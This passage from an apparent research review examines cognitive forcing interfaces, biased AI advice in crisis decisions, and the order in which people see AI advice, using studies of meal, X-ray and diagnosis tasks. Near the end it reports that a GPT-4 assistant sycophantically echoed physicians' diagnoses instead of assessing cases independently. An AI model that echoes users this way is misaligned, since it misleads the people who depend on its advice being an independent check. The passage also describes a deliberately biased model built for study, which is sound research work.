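| Preference | 3.75 | 3.44* | 3.73 | 3.86 |
| Trust | 3.89 | 3.56* | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Difficulty | 2.50 | 2.70 | 3.27 | 2.96 |

The group with high need for cognition did much better overall, but it also followed more of the AI's mistakes. Even with forcing, it accepted 57% of the wrong ingredients, while the group with low need for cognition accepted 50% without forcing. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who dislike thinking use the AI as a shortcut.

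However, the low group was no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. With the simple interfaces, both groups found the right ingredient on fewer than one in ten of the questions where the AI was wrong. The low group followed the AI less on these questions because its members more often chose a different wrong ingredient. They also departed from good advice more often. When the AI was right, accuracy with the simple interfaces was about 85% in the high group and 57% in the low group, calculated from the published means.

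People in the low group may have known less about food or paid less attention. If so, the two groups differed in more than their enjoyment of thinking, and any difference in how forcing affected them could have several causes. The questionnaire also came after the first block, so a frustrating design could already have influenced people's answers about hard thinking.

### Did the high group benefit more?

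Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing benefited people high in need for cognition more than those low in it. When the AI's advice was wrong, the fall in overreliance and the rise in correct full decisions were significant only in the high group, while the rise in correct choices of the carbohydrate source was significant in both groups.

The researchers tested each group separately. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not show that the groups differ, because the two effects may be similar in size, with one estimated less precisely. Showing a difference would require an interaction test of whether the effect of the design depended on the group, and the paper does not report one.

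The published figures allow a rough comparison of the high and low groups. Dividing the change in a group by the square root of its *F* value gives the standard error of the change. In the high group, the share of wrong ingredients accepted fell by 20 points (*F* = 8.80), with a standard error of 20/√8.80, or about 6.7 points. In the low group, it fell by 13 points (*F* = 2.45), with a standard error of about 8.3. The difference between the two falls is 7 points, and its standard error is √(6.7² + 8.3²), or about 10.7. The same calculation gives these results for the other outcomes, all in percentage points.

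| Questions with a wrong suggestion | Benefit in high group | Benefit in low group | Difference | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer wrong ingredients accepted | 20 | 13 | 7 | −14 to 28 |
| Carbohydrate source found more often | 21 | 17 | 4 | −11 to 19 |
| Full decision right more often | 9 | 3 | 6 | −2 to 14 |

All three estimates favour the high group, but all three intervals include zero. The data are compatible with a much larger benefit for people who enjoy thinking, and also with no difference. The experiment was too small to distinguish between these possibilities. For overreliance, the two groups' benefits would have had to differ by about 21 points to reach statistical significance, which is more than the average benefit of 16 points.

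The difference between the groups also depends on the scale. Forcing reduced overreliance by 20 points in the high group and 13 in the low group. But the high group started at 77 and the low group at 50, so overreliance fell by the same proportion in both, 26%.

The full decision gives the strongest hint of a real difference between the groups, but much of that difference arose after people had rejected the AI's ingredient and had to find the best substitute without help. When users of the forcing designs had found the source, they also chose the best substitute about 38% of the time in the high group and about 23% in the low group. With no AI, the share was 37%. Forcing helped the low group find the source almost as much as it helped the high group, but the low group was worse at choosing the substitute. The comparison also rests on few correct full decisions, roughly 24 in the high group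 and 11 in the low group if the designs were evenly spread.

The 2021 results are weak evidence that people with high and low need for cognition benefit differently from cognitive forcing, though they are reason enough to look for a difference. Later experiments measured need for cognition again, and a claim about who benefits needs support from their results.

### The group that objected

Forcing lowered preference by 0.31 points and trust by 0.33 in the high group. In the low group, preference rose slightly and trust did not change. By the same rough calculation, the groups' changes in preference differed by 0.44 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.87. This evidence is borderline, and preference was one of several ratings, but it is stronger than the evidence that the groups differed in benefit.

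The people with the larger measured gain were thus the ones who objected. (The paper also reports a significant rise in complexity for the high group, but the averages it gives, 2.64 and 2.95, are identical to those for all participants. Since the high group's overall average was 2.65, this is probably a copying error.)

It seems odd that the people who enjoy thinking were the ones who disliked a design that encourages it, and the experiment did not ask for their reasons. Perhaps they wanted the explanation immediately and resented having to wait or click for it. Someone who is already willing to check the figures gains little from a delay before seeing them. Catching the AI's mistakes may have lowered their opinion of it, but people with a low need for cognition caught almost as many additional mistakes with forcing and trusted the AI as much as before.

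### Could forcing widen the gap between users?

Buçinca and colleagues compared the two groups because they were worried about intervention-generated inequality. The review *mHealth Technology Design and Evaluation for Early Childhood Health Promotion* uses this public health term for what happens when an intervention helps already advantaged groups more than others, which can widen the gap between them even if everyone benefits. Buçinca and colleagues considered people high in need for cognition the advantaged group because earlier research had found that they make more use of demanding software features.

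The gap in overall accuracy between the groups barely changed. It went from 21 points with the simple interfaces to 24 with forcing for finding the carbohydrate source, and from 19 to 22 for the full decision. Three-point changes could easily be due to chance. The gap in overreliance narrowed from 27 points to 20, because the group high in need for cognition had accepted more wrong suggestions to begin with. With the simple interfaces, there was therefore no clear inequality in resisting bad advice for forcing to worsen. The larger inequality was in the use of correct advice, where the high group did much better.

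*Equity and Accessibility of Washington State's COVID-19 Digital Exposure Notification Tool* describes a model by Veinot and others in which inequalities can arise from differences in how well an intervention works, and also in who can get it (access), who starts using it (uptake) and who keeps using it (adherence). Participants in the meal experiment had to use the design they were shown, but people can often turn off an annoying feature in ordinary software. If the high group dislikes forcing most, its members might be the first to turn it off, and they would then lose any advantage it gave them.

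Buçinca and colleagues suggest stricter forcing for people low in need for cognition, who might benefit more from it and still accept it. The ratings partly support this, since forcing did not make the low group like or trust the system less. The performance results are less encouraging, because when the AI's advice was wrong, the low group with forcing chose a different wrong ingredient on 39% of the questions, slightly more often than it followed the AI. A stricter design would make these people rely more on their own judgment, which was often poor.

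Participants low in need for cognition may also have lost more accuracy when the AI was right. By the same estimate from the published means, their accuracy in those cases fell from 57% to 50%, compared with a fall from about 85% to 81% in the high group. These estimates are too imprecise to confirm the difference, but a designer should check for such losses before making the interface stricter.

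### Research on effort that helps

Buçinca and colleagues cite research on education and data visualisation to explain why people might dislike a design that helps them. In the visualisation studies, harder-to-read graphics improved comprehension and recall, but people did not necessarily prefer them. The education study, *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019), compared two ways of teaching physics to 149 Harvard students.

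The researchers randomly divided the students into two groups for two classes, one on static equilibrium and one on fluids. Each group had one active class and one passive lecture, in opposite order. Both formats used the same handouts, slides and solutions. In the lecture, the instructor solved the example problems while students filled in the answers. In the active class, students first tried each problem in small groups and then received the solution, which is similar to a judgment-first design, where people make their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation.

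After each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and took a 12-question multiple-choice test. Active teaching raised test scores by 0.46 standard deviations but lowered the feeling of learning by 0.56. Students also expressed a stronger wish to have all their physics classes taught like the passive lecture. Deslauriers and colleagues concluded that students had mistaken the extra effort for a sign of poor learning.

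The statistician Gelman (2023), in *Students learn more from active classrooms, but they think they're learning less!*, finds the results believable but doubts that explanation. He thinks it more likely that struggling with problems makes students aware of how much they don't know. If so, the lower rating partly reflects accurate self-knowledge, which he suggests could be a good thing. The fall in trust in the meal experiment may likewise reflect something true that people learned about the AI.

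Other classroom studies differ on how common the effect is. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that, in college classes with a lot of group activity, 67.5% of surveyed students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. But *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* describes a randomised crossover trial in which medical students felt they learned more in the active sessions. The paper suggests that students at this stage may be better judges of their own learning.

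Dislike can also fade. Deslauriers said in a Harvard news article (2019) that overall course evaluations had risen in every Harvard course he and his colleagues converted to active learning. Participants in the meal experiment used each design only briefly, so their ratings were first impressions.

The comparison with the physics students is limited because they preferred the lecture although they learned less from it, whereas people in the meal experiment did about equally well overall with both kinds of interface. Participants who preferred the simpler interface gave up protection against wrong advice but, on average, were no less accurate. That preference is reasonable where following wrong advice is no more harmful than missing a correct suggestion.

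### Is mental effort unpleasant in itself?

People may also dislike forcing because mental effort is itself unpleasant. David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024), in *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*, combined 170 studies in which 4,670 people had done 358 tasks, from flight simulation to surgery. All the studies used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that asks how hard people had to work and how "insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed, and annoyed" they felt. Tasks that people found more effortful also tended to frustrate them more (β = 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96). The association held across levels of education and types of task, but was somewhat weaker in studies from Asia.

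David and colleagues conclude that mental effort is inherently unpleasant, and they suggest that this may be true even for people high in need for cognition. On this view, such people seek out hard problems because they value the rewards more, such as a feeling of mastery, or because they succeed more often. Chess players, for example, would enjoy the game despite the effort. This could help explain the high group's ratings in the meal experiment, because a 30-second wait offers no feeling of mastery. But need for cognition was not among the 15 characteristics they tested, so their suggestion remains a hypothesis.

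The meta-analysis compared average ratings for whole tasks, so it does not show that a particular person feels worse when she tries harder. None of the studies manipulated effort, and frustration might make a task feel more effortful, rather than effort causing frustration. Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026) argue in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?* that the question about working hard captures the difficulty of a task more than the intensity of thinking. They also doubt whether the studies included thinking that people had chosen to do, which theories of motivation predict will feel better. Forcing designs mostly impose thinking on people, so the meta-analysis may be a better guide to forcing than to thinking in general. Advice on request is a partial exception, because the user decides whether to see the advice.

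The evidence that people avoid demanding tasks is stronger, because it includes what they do as well as what they report. Otto and colleagues describe experiments with a memory task in which people watch a series of letters and decide whether each one matches the letter a certain number of steps earlier. Participants gave up money and accepted physical pain to avoid the hardest versions. Researchers do not agree on why such effort feels unpleasant. One theory is that concentrating on one task means giving up whatever else the mind could be doing.

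Someone who does small online jobs for money loses half a minute of earning time whenever an interface makes her wait, whether or not she spends it studying the photograph. The ratings in the meal experiment cannot separate a dislike of thinking from a dislike of waiting or extra clicks. This matters to designers, who could shorten a wait without removing the reason to think. If people dislike the thinking itself, David and colleagues recommend supporting them or rewarding them for it, for example by pointing out what they have achieved.

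## A 2026 test with biased advice on mental health emergencies

In the meal experiment, anyone who looked carefully at the plate could catch the AI's mistake. Biased advice is harder to catch because each recommendation can look reasonable on its own even when the advice as a whole treats one group of people worse than another. *Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition on Biased AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Vejandla, Ray and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing against such advice. In 2023, *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* had noted that researchers had not yet explored how forcing might affect psychiatric decisions.

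In the test, 373 participants made decisions about the risk of violence. According to *AI Watchdog*, three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, "particularly among participants low in need for cognition". This suggests that forcing helped those participants even less, but not necessarily that it made their decisions worse. The summary in *AI Watchdog* contains no effect sizes or ratings of effort, so it doesn't show how close the interventions came to reducing the bias or how much effort they took.

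An earlier experiment on the same kind of decision measured how much biased advice affects people and tested a remedy that required no extra work from them.

### How biased advice changed decisions

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 non-experts through social media and university email lists. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, all about men in a mental health emergency. For each call, they chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent.

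The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion, so the same summary could describe a white man to one participant and a Black man to another. Some summaries identified the man as Muslim, and the rest did not mention religion. This let the researchers measure bias without knowing the right decision for any call. If participants called the police more often for Black men, the difference could not come from the circumstances, which were the same on average.

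One group of participants had no AI. The other four received advice from either a biased or an unbiased version of GPT-2, an older language model. The researchers had made both versions by training the model further. The biased version was much more likely to suggest calling the police if the man was Black or Muslim. MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, a news article about the study, reports that participants did not know the advice could be biased.

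The advice was also either a recommendation to take an action ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag that only described the call ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). Participants in the flag groups saw no flag when the model would have recommended medical help.

The table gives odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A ratio of 1 means that participants were equally likely to call the police for both groups of men, and a ratio above 1 means that they called the police more often for Black or Muslim men.

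| | No AI | Biased recommendations | Biased flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clinicians** | | | |
| Black men, compared with white men | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) |
| Muslim men, compared with no religion mentioned | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |
| **Non-experts** | | | |
| Black men, compared with white men | 1.10 (0.81–1.50) | 1.55 (1.13–2.11) | 1.02 (0.73–1.42) |
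| Muslim men, compared with no religion mentioned | 0.73 (0.53–1.01) | 1.72 (1.24–2.38) | 0.83 (0.58–1.17) |

An odds ratio of 1.54 would mean, for example, that a clinician who called the police for 30% of white men would call them for about 40% of Black men in the same circumstances. Clinicians were about as susceptible to the biased recommendations as non-experts. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a hiring study with a similar pattern. People with a race-biased AI picked the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without AI chose equally across groups.

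Participants without AI showed no significant bias in either direction. Adam and colleagues caution that stating a man's race outright may not trigger unconscious prejudice the way a name, voice or photograph might, so the same people could be biased in other settings.

### What the flags changed

With biased flags, none of the four odds ratios was significantly different from 1. That alone does not show that flags were better than recommendations, just as the separate tests by need for cognition in the meal experiment did not show a difference between the two groups. The published intervals allow a rough direct comparison. Among clinicians, the odds ratio for Muslim men was about 1.9 times as high with biased recommendations as with biased flags (95% interval 1.1 to 3.3). Among non-experts, it was about 2.1 times as high (1.3 to 3.3). For Black men, neither group alone shows a clear difference,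 but combining them gives a ratio of about 1.5 (1.03 to 2.1). Flags probably reduced the bias, and the evidence is stronger for religion than for race.

They seem to have done so mainly because people followed them less. Adam and colleagues also compared how likely participants were to call the police when the AI's advice favored calling and when it did not. An odds ratio of 1 means the advice had no influence.

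| | Recommendations, unbiased AI | Recommendations, biased AI | Flags, unbiased AI | Flags, biased AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

Non-experts made unbiased decisions because they hardly responded to flags from either version. A designer could achieve the same result by removing the AI.

The results for clinicians are more encouraging. Clinicians followed flags from the unbiased model to some extent (95% interval 1.04 to 2.38) but not flags from the biased one, although the difference is only borderline significant. Adam and colleagues suggest that one reason is that the biased model pointed to the police more often overall, which clinicians may have found unreasonable. If so, they were reacting to the number of flags and might not have resisted an equally biased model that flagged fewer calls.

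Flags also led both clinicians and non-experts to use the unbiased advice less. The experiment can't show how much good advice went unused, because its main analysis did not score decisions as right or wrong, and an unbiased model can still be inaccurate. It therefore has no direct equivalent of the overreliance and underreliance measured in the meal experiment.

### Why flags may work without extra effort

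In the MIT EECS article, Hammaad Adam, the study's lead author, explains that telling someone to call the police leaves little room for doubt, whereas a flag "leaves room for a participant's own interpretation". A participant can accept that a call carries some risk of violence and still judge the risk too low to involve the police. To reject a recommendation, she has to decide that the AI is wrong, while a flag only leaves her with the decision that the instructions already asked her to make.

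Overruling a recommendation may also be unpleasant in itself. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) presents a mathematical model in which a decision-maker incurs a penalty for departing from the recommended action. For example, a judge who fears the repercussions of releasing a defendant may follow an algorithm's recommendation to jail him, even with private information that he is not dangerous. People in this model rely too much on advice even after thinking about the case, so making them think longer would not solve the problem. Advice that names no action might solve it, because people would have less to overrule.

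This explanation fits the emergency decisions fairly well. A participant who sends medical help against the AI's recommendation would look at fault if the man attacked the paramedics. But a flag for violence could create the same worry, and Adam and colleagues did not test which explanation is correct. The absence of a flag is also easy to overlook, so people in the flag groups may have noticed the advice less often.

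Adam thinks the approach could work in hiring, where an employer might see a flag for a "possible lack of experience" instead of an instruction to reject the applicant. But an employer who trusts the flag could still turn down the same people. In the article, he says that presenting advice differently can limit the harm from biased models, "though not necessarily" eliminate it.

### Why forcing may not remove bias

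Examining the AI's advice helps only if people can find something wrong with it. Unlike a photograph of a meal, a crisis call contains no evidence of the AI's error. The participant reads about one Black man and sees the AI recommend calling the police, but never sees what it would have recommended if he had been white.

Even participants who kept a tally would have trouble detecting the bias over eight calls. Suppose that a biased model recommends the police for 60% of Black men and 30% of white men, and that a participant sees four of each. The model would recommend the police for at least two more Black men than white men in about 43% of such sessions. A fair model that recommends the police for 45% of both groups would produce a gap that large in about 14% of sessions. Most participants with the biased model would therefore see no striking pattern, and the rest could attribute it to differences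 between the calls.

Totals for many cases would reveal the bias more reliably, but people can misread those too. Hsee and Li (2022), in *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, found that judgments about whether a decision-maker discriminates depend on how the figures are framed. People overlook information that they could infer from the figures but that is not stated.

This explanation is incomplete, because people don't have to detect an AI's bias to avoid copying it. In the experiment by Adam and colleagues, participants without AI showed no clear bias, so participants with AI could have avoided it by relying on their own judgment. A forcing design that made people rely less on the AI should therefore have reduced the bias. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) also gives some reason to expect this. It found that psychologists were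 more willing to accept an AI's recommendations about which patients need what care when these matched their own judgment, so someone who had already decided to send medical help should be harder to persuade to call the police.

Forcing may not have had this effect because the decision was so uncertain. A person who knows that rice is starchy can be confident that the AI is wrong about the beans, but nobody can be nearly as confident, after reading a short summary, that a man in crisis will not become violent. If the AI disagrees with a participant, she may reasonably take its advice as a sign that she has missed something. Thinking longer could even make the danger of ignoring a warning more vivid. Testing these hypotheses would require a record of what people thought before and after they saw the advice.

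Forcing would also fail if the participants were biased themselves, because relying more on their own judgment would replace the bias in the advice with their own. Prompts to reflect have a poor record against people's own prejudices. *Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements*, a 2025 systematic review, includes nine studies in which people had to pause, reflect or follow a corrective routine before making a judgment. Only three of these interventions were effective. The clearest real-world success was a police programme that went far beyond on-screen prompts, combining classroom teaching with simulator practice and immediate feedback.

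### Could the 2026 test have missed a useful effect?

A test with 373 people could easily return a null result even if forcing had a useful effect. If Vejandla and colleagues divided their participants evenly between three forcing designs and a comparison group, each group would have had about 93 people. The groups in the 2022 experiment were similar in size, ranging from 79 to 114, so the intervals from that experiment indicate roughly how precise such a test would be.

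Suppose the biased advice produces an odds ratio of 1.54 in the comparison group, as it did for clinicians in 2022, and each person decides eight cases. A forcing design that removed the bias completely would have only about a one-in-three chance of showing a statistically significant benefit over the comparison group. Pooling the three forcing designs would raise that chance to about one in two. A design that halved the bias, on a logarithmic scale, would produce a significant result about one time in eight. Detecting that improvement 80% of the time would take about 1,100 people in each group, or fewer people with more cases each.

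These figures depend on the assumptions, and a more strongly biased AI or more decisions per person would make the test more sensitive. But without an effect size and its interval, the failure to find a benefit is weak evidence that forcing does not work against bias. The result does mean that designers cannot assume the improvement in the meal experiment will carry over to biased advice.

The finding about need for cognition requires even more caution because it compares the effect of forcing in two subgroups. Under the same assumptions, if forcing completely removed the bias among people high in need for cognition, it would also have to raise the odds ratio among people low in need for cognition from 1.54 to about 2.8 for the difference between the subgroups to be statistically significant. The finding points in the same direction as one that Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021, which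 is equally uncertain.

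## Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's

Asking people for their own judgment first records what they thought before they saw the AI's advice. Researchers can then see who changed their minds and whether the change helped. Designers use this design mainly to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. The 2021 meal experiment included it, but the published results pool all three forcing designs, so the evidence on this one alone comes from other experiments.

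### How a first answer can help or hurt

Anchoring occurs because people often estimate by starting from a value they already have and adjusting it, usually by too little. Suppose a vet reading a dog's X-ray on her own would put the chance of an abnormality at 20%, while an AI program puts it at 80%. If she sees the AI's figure first, she might adjust it down to 65% and report the abnormality. If she records her own 20% first, she might adjust it up to 35% and report nothing. An ideal reasoner would reach the same conclusion either way, because the X-ray and the advice are the same.

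Psychologists who study advice measure the weight a person gives to it. If *x* is the answer the person would give alone, *a* the advice and *y* the person's final answer, the weight is (*y* − *x*)/(*a* − *x*). The vet gives the AI a weight of 0.75 when she sees its figure first and 0.25 when she records her own first. Which order is better depends on whether she or the AI is more accurate. If the AI is much better at reading X-rays, recording her judgment first will make her diagnoses worse, because she will anchor on her own mistakes.

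Recording an answer first also lets people see where they disagree with the AI. A vet who sees the AI's figure first may never find out that she would have answered differently, so she has no particular reason to look again. If she has already written down her own answer, she can compare the two and knows which findings to check when they differ.

She may still not change her mind. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reviews several reasons why people are slow to reverse a decision. They don't want to waste effort already spent, and they tend to look for evidence that they were right. Reopening a finished case also takes effort, as does returning to a task after an interruption. One study in the review found that people who reversed a decision felt more regret afterwards, even though the reversals had improved the outcome.

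If people check the case when they see that the AI disagrees with them, their agreement with it should fall mainly when its advice is wrong. If they simply keep their first answer, agreement should also fall when the advice is right.

### Small effects among laypeople

Early experiments with laypeople found that recording a judgment first had little effect. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) had participants record a provisional prediction before they saw an algorithm's. According to Fogliato and colleagues, this improved overall predictive performance only marginally. In a similar experiment in 2021, Fogliato and two other researchers did not detect anchoring or a difference in performance.

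A marginal overall gain does not show whether people agreed less only with wrong advice. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) summarises Green and Chen's own standards for such systems: people should predict more accurately with the algorithm than without it, adjust their use of it to its accuracy and errors, and use it without bias about race, gender or other sensitive attributes. Recording a judgment first is supposed to help with the second standard, and testing that requires separate results for right and wrong advice.

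### Veterinary radiologists and 40 X-rays of dogs

*Who Goes First?* reports an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each. The AI showed its confidence in every finding and marked those it rated at 60% or more with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw this information from the start. The other eight entered provisional answers, clicked a button to see the AI's, and could then revise their own.

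Radiologists who saw the AI's flags from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who answered first (one-sided *p* = 0.07, significance threshold 0.1). The clearest sign of anchoring appeared around the 60% cut-off. The AI assigns almost the same probability to findings just below and just above it, but marks only those above with a triangle. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above, compared with 25% and 40% for those who answered first. A regression analysis confirmed that the jump was larger when radiologists saw the flags from the start.

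Agreement with the AI fell whether its advice was right or wrong. The table shows error rates for the findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least. For these findings, it is clearest who was right. The first two rows are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| | AI shown at once | Judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | 38% | 34% |
| Right advice rejected | 4% | 6% |
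| Accuracy on all 33 findings | 91% | 90% |

Recording a judgment first reduced overreliance by 4 points and raised underreliance by 2. In two-option decisions, that combination improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than two-thirds of the time, and this AI was right about 94% of the time. But the drop in overreliance was about as large as its standard error, and the rise in underreliance was only somewhat larger than its own, so with 19 participants either could be due to chance.

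The radiologists who answered first hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of those that had disagreed with the AI. Their final answers were therefore almost the same as they would have been without the AI, and in this experiment the design did little to make people examine disagreements.

The radiologists would probably have done better if they had changed more answers. Their accuracy was 90%, the AI's was 94%, and the two agreed on 89% of findings, which implies that the AI was right in about two-thirds of the disagreements that remained at the end. However, accuracy is biased toward anyone who reports few abnormalities. Only 7% of the findings were present, so answering "absent" every time would have scored 93%. The radiologists reported more findings than the AI and missed slightly fewer real ones, and for a sick animal a missed abnormality may matter more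 than a false alarm.

Anchoring also depended on how urgent the finding was. When the AI flagged a finding that did not need urgent care, radiologists reported it 76% of the time if they saw the flag at once and 65% if they answered first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people put more effort into critical findings anyway. They chose this comparison after seeing the results, but it suggests that recording a judgment first may help least when a mistake would do the most harm.

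When radiologists who saw the AI's output first reported a finding it had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who answered first. Seeing the AI first therefore did not simply make them passive. Radiologists who have already committed to an answer may be less troubled when the AI disagrees.

### Second readers in radiology

In radiology, software that marks suspicious areas on a scan is called a second reader if its marks appear only after the radiologist has read the scan unaided, and a concurrent reader if they are visible from the start. A second reader can mark areas the radiologist missed, but it cannot shorten the unaided reading.

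The veterinary experiment compared these two arrangements. Accuracy was almost the same in both, and participants took a little over three minutes per image on average in each. Fogliato and colleagues had expected the extra step to slow people down. They suggest that participants who saw the AI's advice immediately may have spent time considering it, but individual speeds also varied so much that the experiment could have missed a real difference.

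*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies in which simultaneous review, where clinicians consider the AI's output alongside their own assessment, outperformed sequential hand-off. This is only indirect evidence about recording a judgment first, because the AI can also go first in a sequential hand-off.

Concurrent use may do better because many specialists already give the AI too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was better than 78% of them at separating positive from negative cases, but its assistance did not improve their average accuracy. The researchers attributed this to "automation neglect", meaning the radiologists relied on the AI less than its accuracy justified. Asking them to commit to an answer first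 would probably have made the neglect worse.

Other readers rely on the AI too much. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews evidence that readers' accuracy fell sharply when an AI gave wrong suggestions or missed a cancer. Sánchez describes a well-calibrated clinician as one who forms hypotheses before consulting the AI and then checks any disagreement, but presents this as a conceptual framework, not a tested result. This habit could protect the readers in those studies but harm those who neglect good advice.

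The review's best evidence that AI saves reading time comes from MASAI, a Swedish mammography trial with 105,934 participants. AI-supported reading reduced workload by 44% and raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. The trial compared AI support with standard double reading, so it too leaves open whether radiologists should read a scan unaided before they see the AI's marks.

### Physicians with a language model

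Large language models can explain their diagnoses and compare them with a doctor's, so physicians might reconsider their first answers more readily than the veterinary radiologists did. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested this with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. The physicians worked for an hour on written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then gave a final diagnosis and the next steps in care. Graders scored each answer out of 19 without knowing its source.

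The researchers randomly assigned whole sessions of up to five physicians to one of two orders. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group could use the AI from the start. The 43 in the AI-second group first answered with conventional resources such as Google and medical databases. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, which was supposed to produce its own assessment and then compare it with theirs.

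| | Score or time |
|---|---|
| AI-second group, before seeing the AI | 75% |
| AI-second group, final answers | 82% |
| AI-first group, final answers | 85% |
| Time per case, AI-second group | 688 seconds |
| Time per case, AI-first group | 631 seconds |

The 3-point difference between the final scores was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). Those items account for only 4 of the 19 marks, so the difference is about a third of a mark per case. The AI alone scored between 87% and 90% (the paper's figures differ), so anchoring on it would usually help.

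Unlike the veterinary radiologists, the physicians often changed their minds. The AI-second group's scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after the physicians saw the AI's response. The comparison of the two assessments may have helped, or adding a good idea to a written answer may be easier than reversing a yes-or-no decision. Some of the gain may also have come from a second attempt, since no group revised its answers without AI.

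The 12 cases in which scores fell show that recording a judgment does not fully protect it. Everett and colleagues did not measure agreement separately for right and wrong suggestions, so the trial can't show whether answering first helped the physicians reject bad ones. They compared overall quality, and answering first had no advantage on that measure.

### When the AI anchors on the doctor

Another problem with the AI-second group is that a language model may adjust its answer to match the physician's when it receives that answer along with the case. Earlier software that only read X-rays did not have this problem, because its result did not depend on what the radiologist had written.

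The researchers had told the model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's input, but when they read the transcripts, it did not seem to have done so. They then took 29 cases from each group, matched by case, and checked how often the AI's answer contained all three of a physician's initial diagnoses. This happened in 3% of cases when the model had not received the physician's answers and in 48% when it had. Complete overlap in the recommended next steps rose from 24% to 52%.

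Everett and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Sycophancy undermines the main argument for recording a judgment first, because the AI may not disagree when disagreement should make a physician look again. A physician with the wrong diagnosis could see it repeated in the AI's supposedly independent assessment and become more confident in it. The lower scores in the AI-second group may therefore partly reflect worse advice rather than physicians' reluctance to change their minds.

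The obvious remedy is to store the person's answer separately and withhold it from the model until the model has generated its own. The trial did not test this, but it showed that instructing the model is not enough. Some interfaces deliberately give the model the user's answer. In one, tested by Chen and Gero (2026) in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, users draft a tentative reply and the chatbot builds on it. The chatbot's response may be more useful as a result, but it cannot serve as an independent check.

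### Early and late access with 10 or 30 minutes

Forming a judgment takes time, so the value of doing it first should depend on how much time a person has. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested this with 393 people in the United States. Each played a city council member deciding whether to accept a company's offer to address water contamination it had caused if the city dropped its lawsuits. They wrote an essay justifying their decision, using seven documents that differed in relevance, trustworthiness and position on the offer.

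Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. They could consult a chatbot about the documents only in the first third of that time (early), throughout (continuous), only in the last third (late) or not at all. Late access is a looser version of recording a judgment first, because participants had to begin the work on their own but did not have to record a decision before using the chatbot. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and assessments of the documents' trustworthiness, and lost points for errors, invented material and repetition.

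| Average essay score | Early | Continuous | Late | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

Early and late access make the best comparison because both groups had the same amount of time with the chatbot and the same amount of time alone, and only the order differed. Early access was better by about two points with 10 minutes, but late access was better by more than one point with 30 minutes.

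The effect of timing clearly depended on the time available (*p* < 0.001 for the interaction), but the evidence for this reversal is stronger at 10 minutes than at 30. With 10 minutes, early and continuous access were both significantly better than late access, though neither was significantly better than no chatbot. With 30 minutes, no two groups differed significantly in essay scores. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the advantage of late over early access at between 0.1 and 2.4 points, before correcting for multiple comparisons. This advantage is probably real but could be very small.

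With a 10-minute limit, late access failed because the chatbot became available only for about the last three minutes, when people needed to finish writing. In that group, 38% reported that they could not use it effectively, and participants added less than one argument on average after it appeared.

With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start seem to have stopped thinking too soon. They received an average of 6.7 valid arguments from it, compared with 3.7 for people with late access, but included fewer in their essays. In the extra 20 minutes, they came up with almost no additional arguments of their own, while people with late access or no chatbot came up with about two more. Afterwards, people with no chatbot could summarise about three of the seven documents, while those who had it from the start could summarise two.

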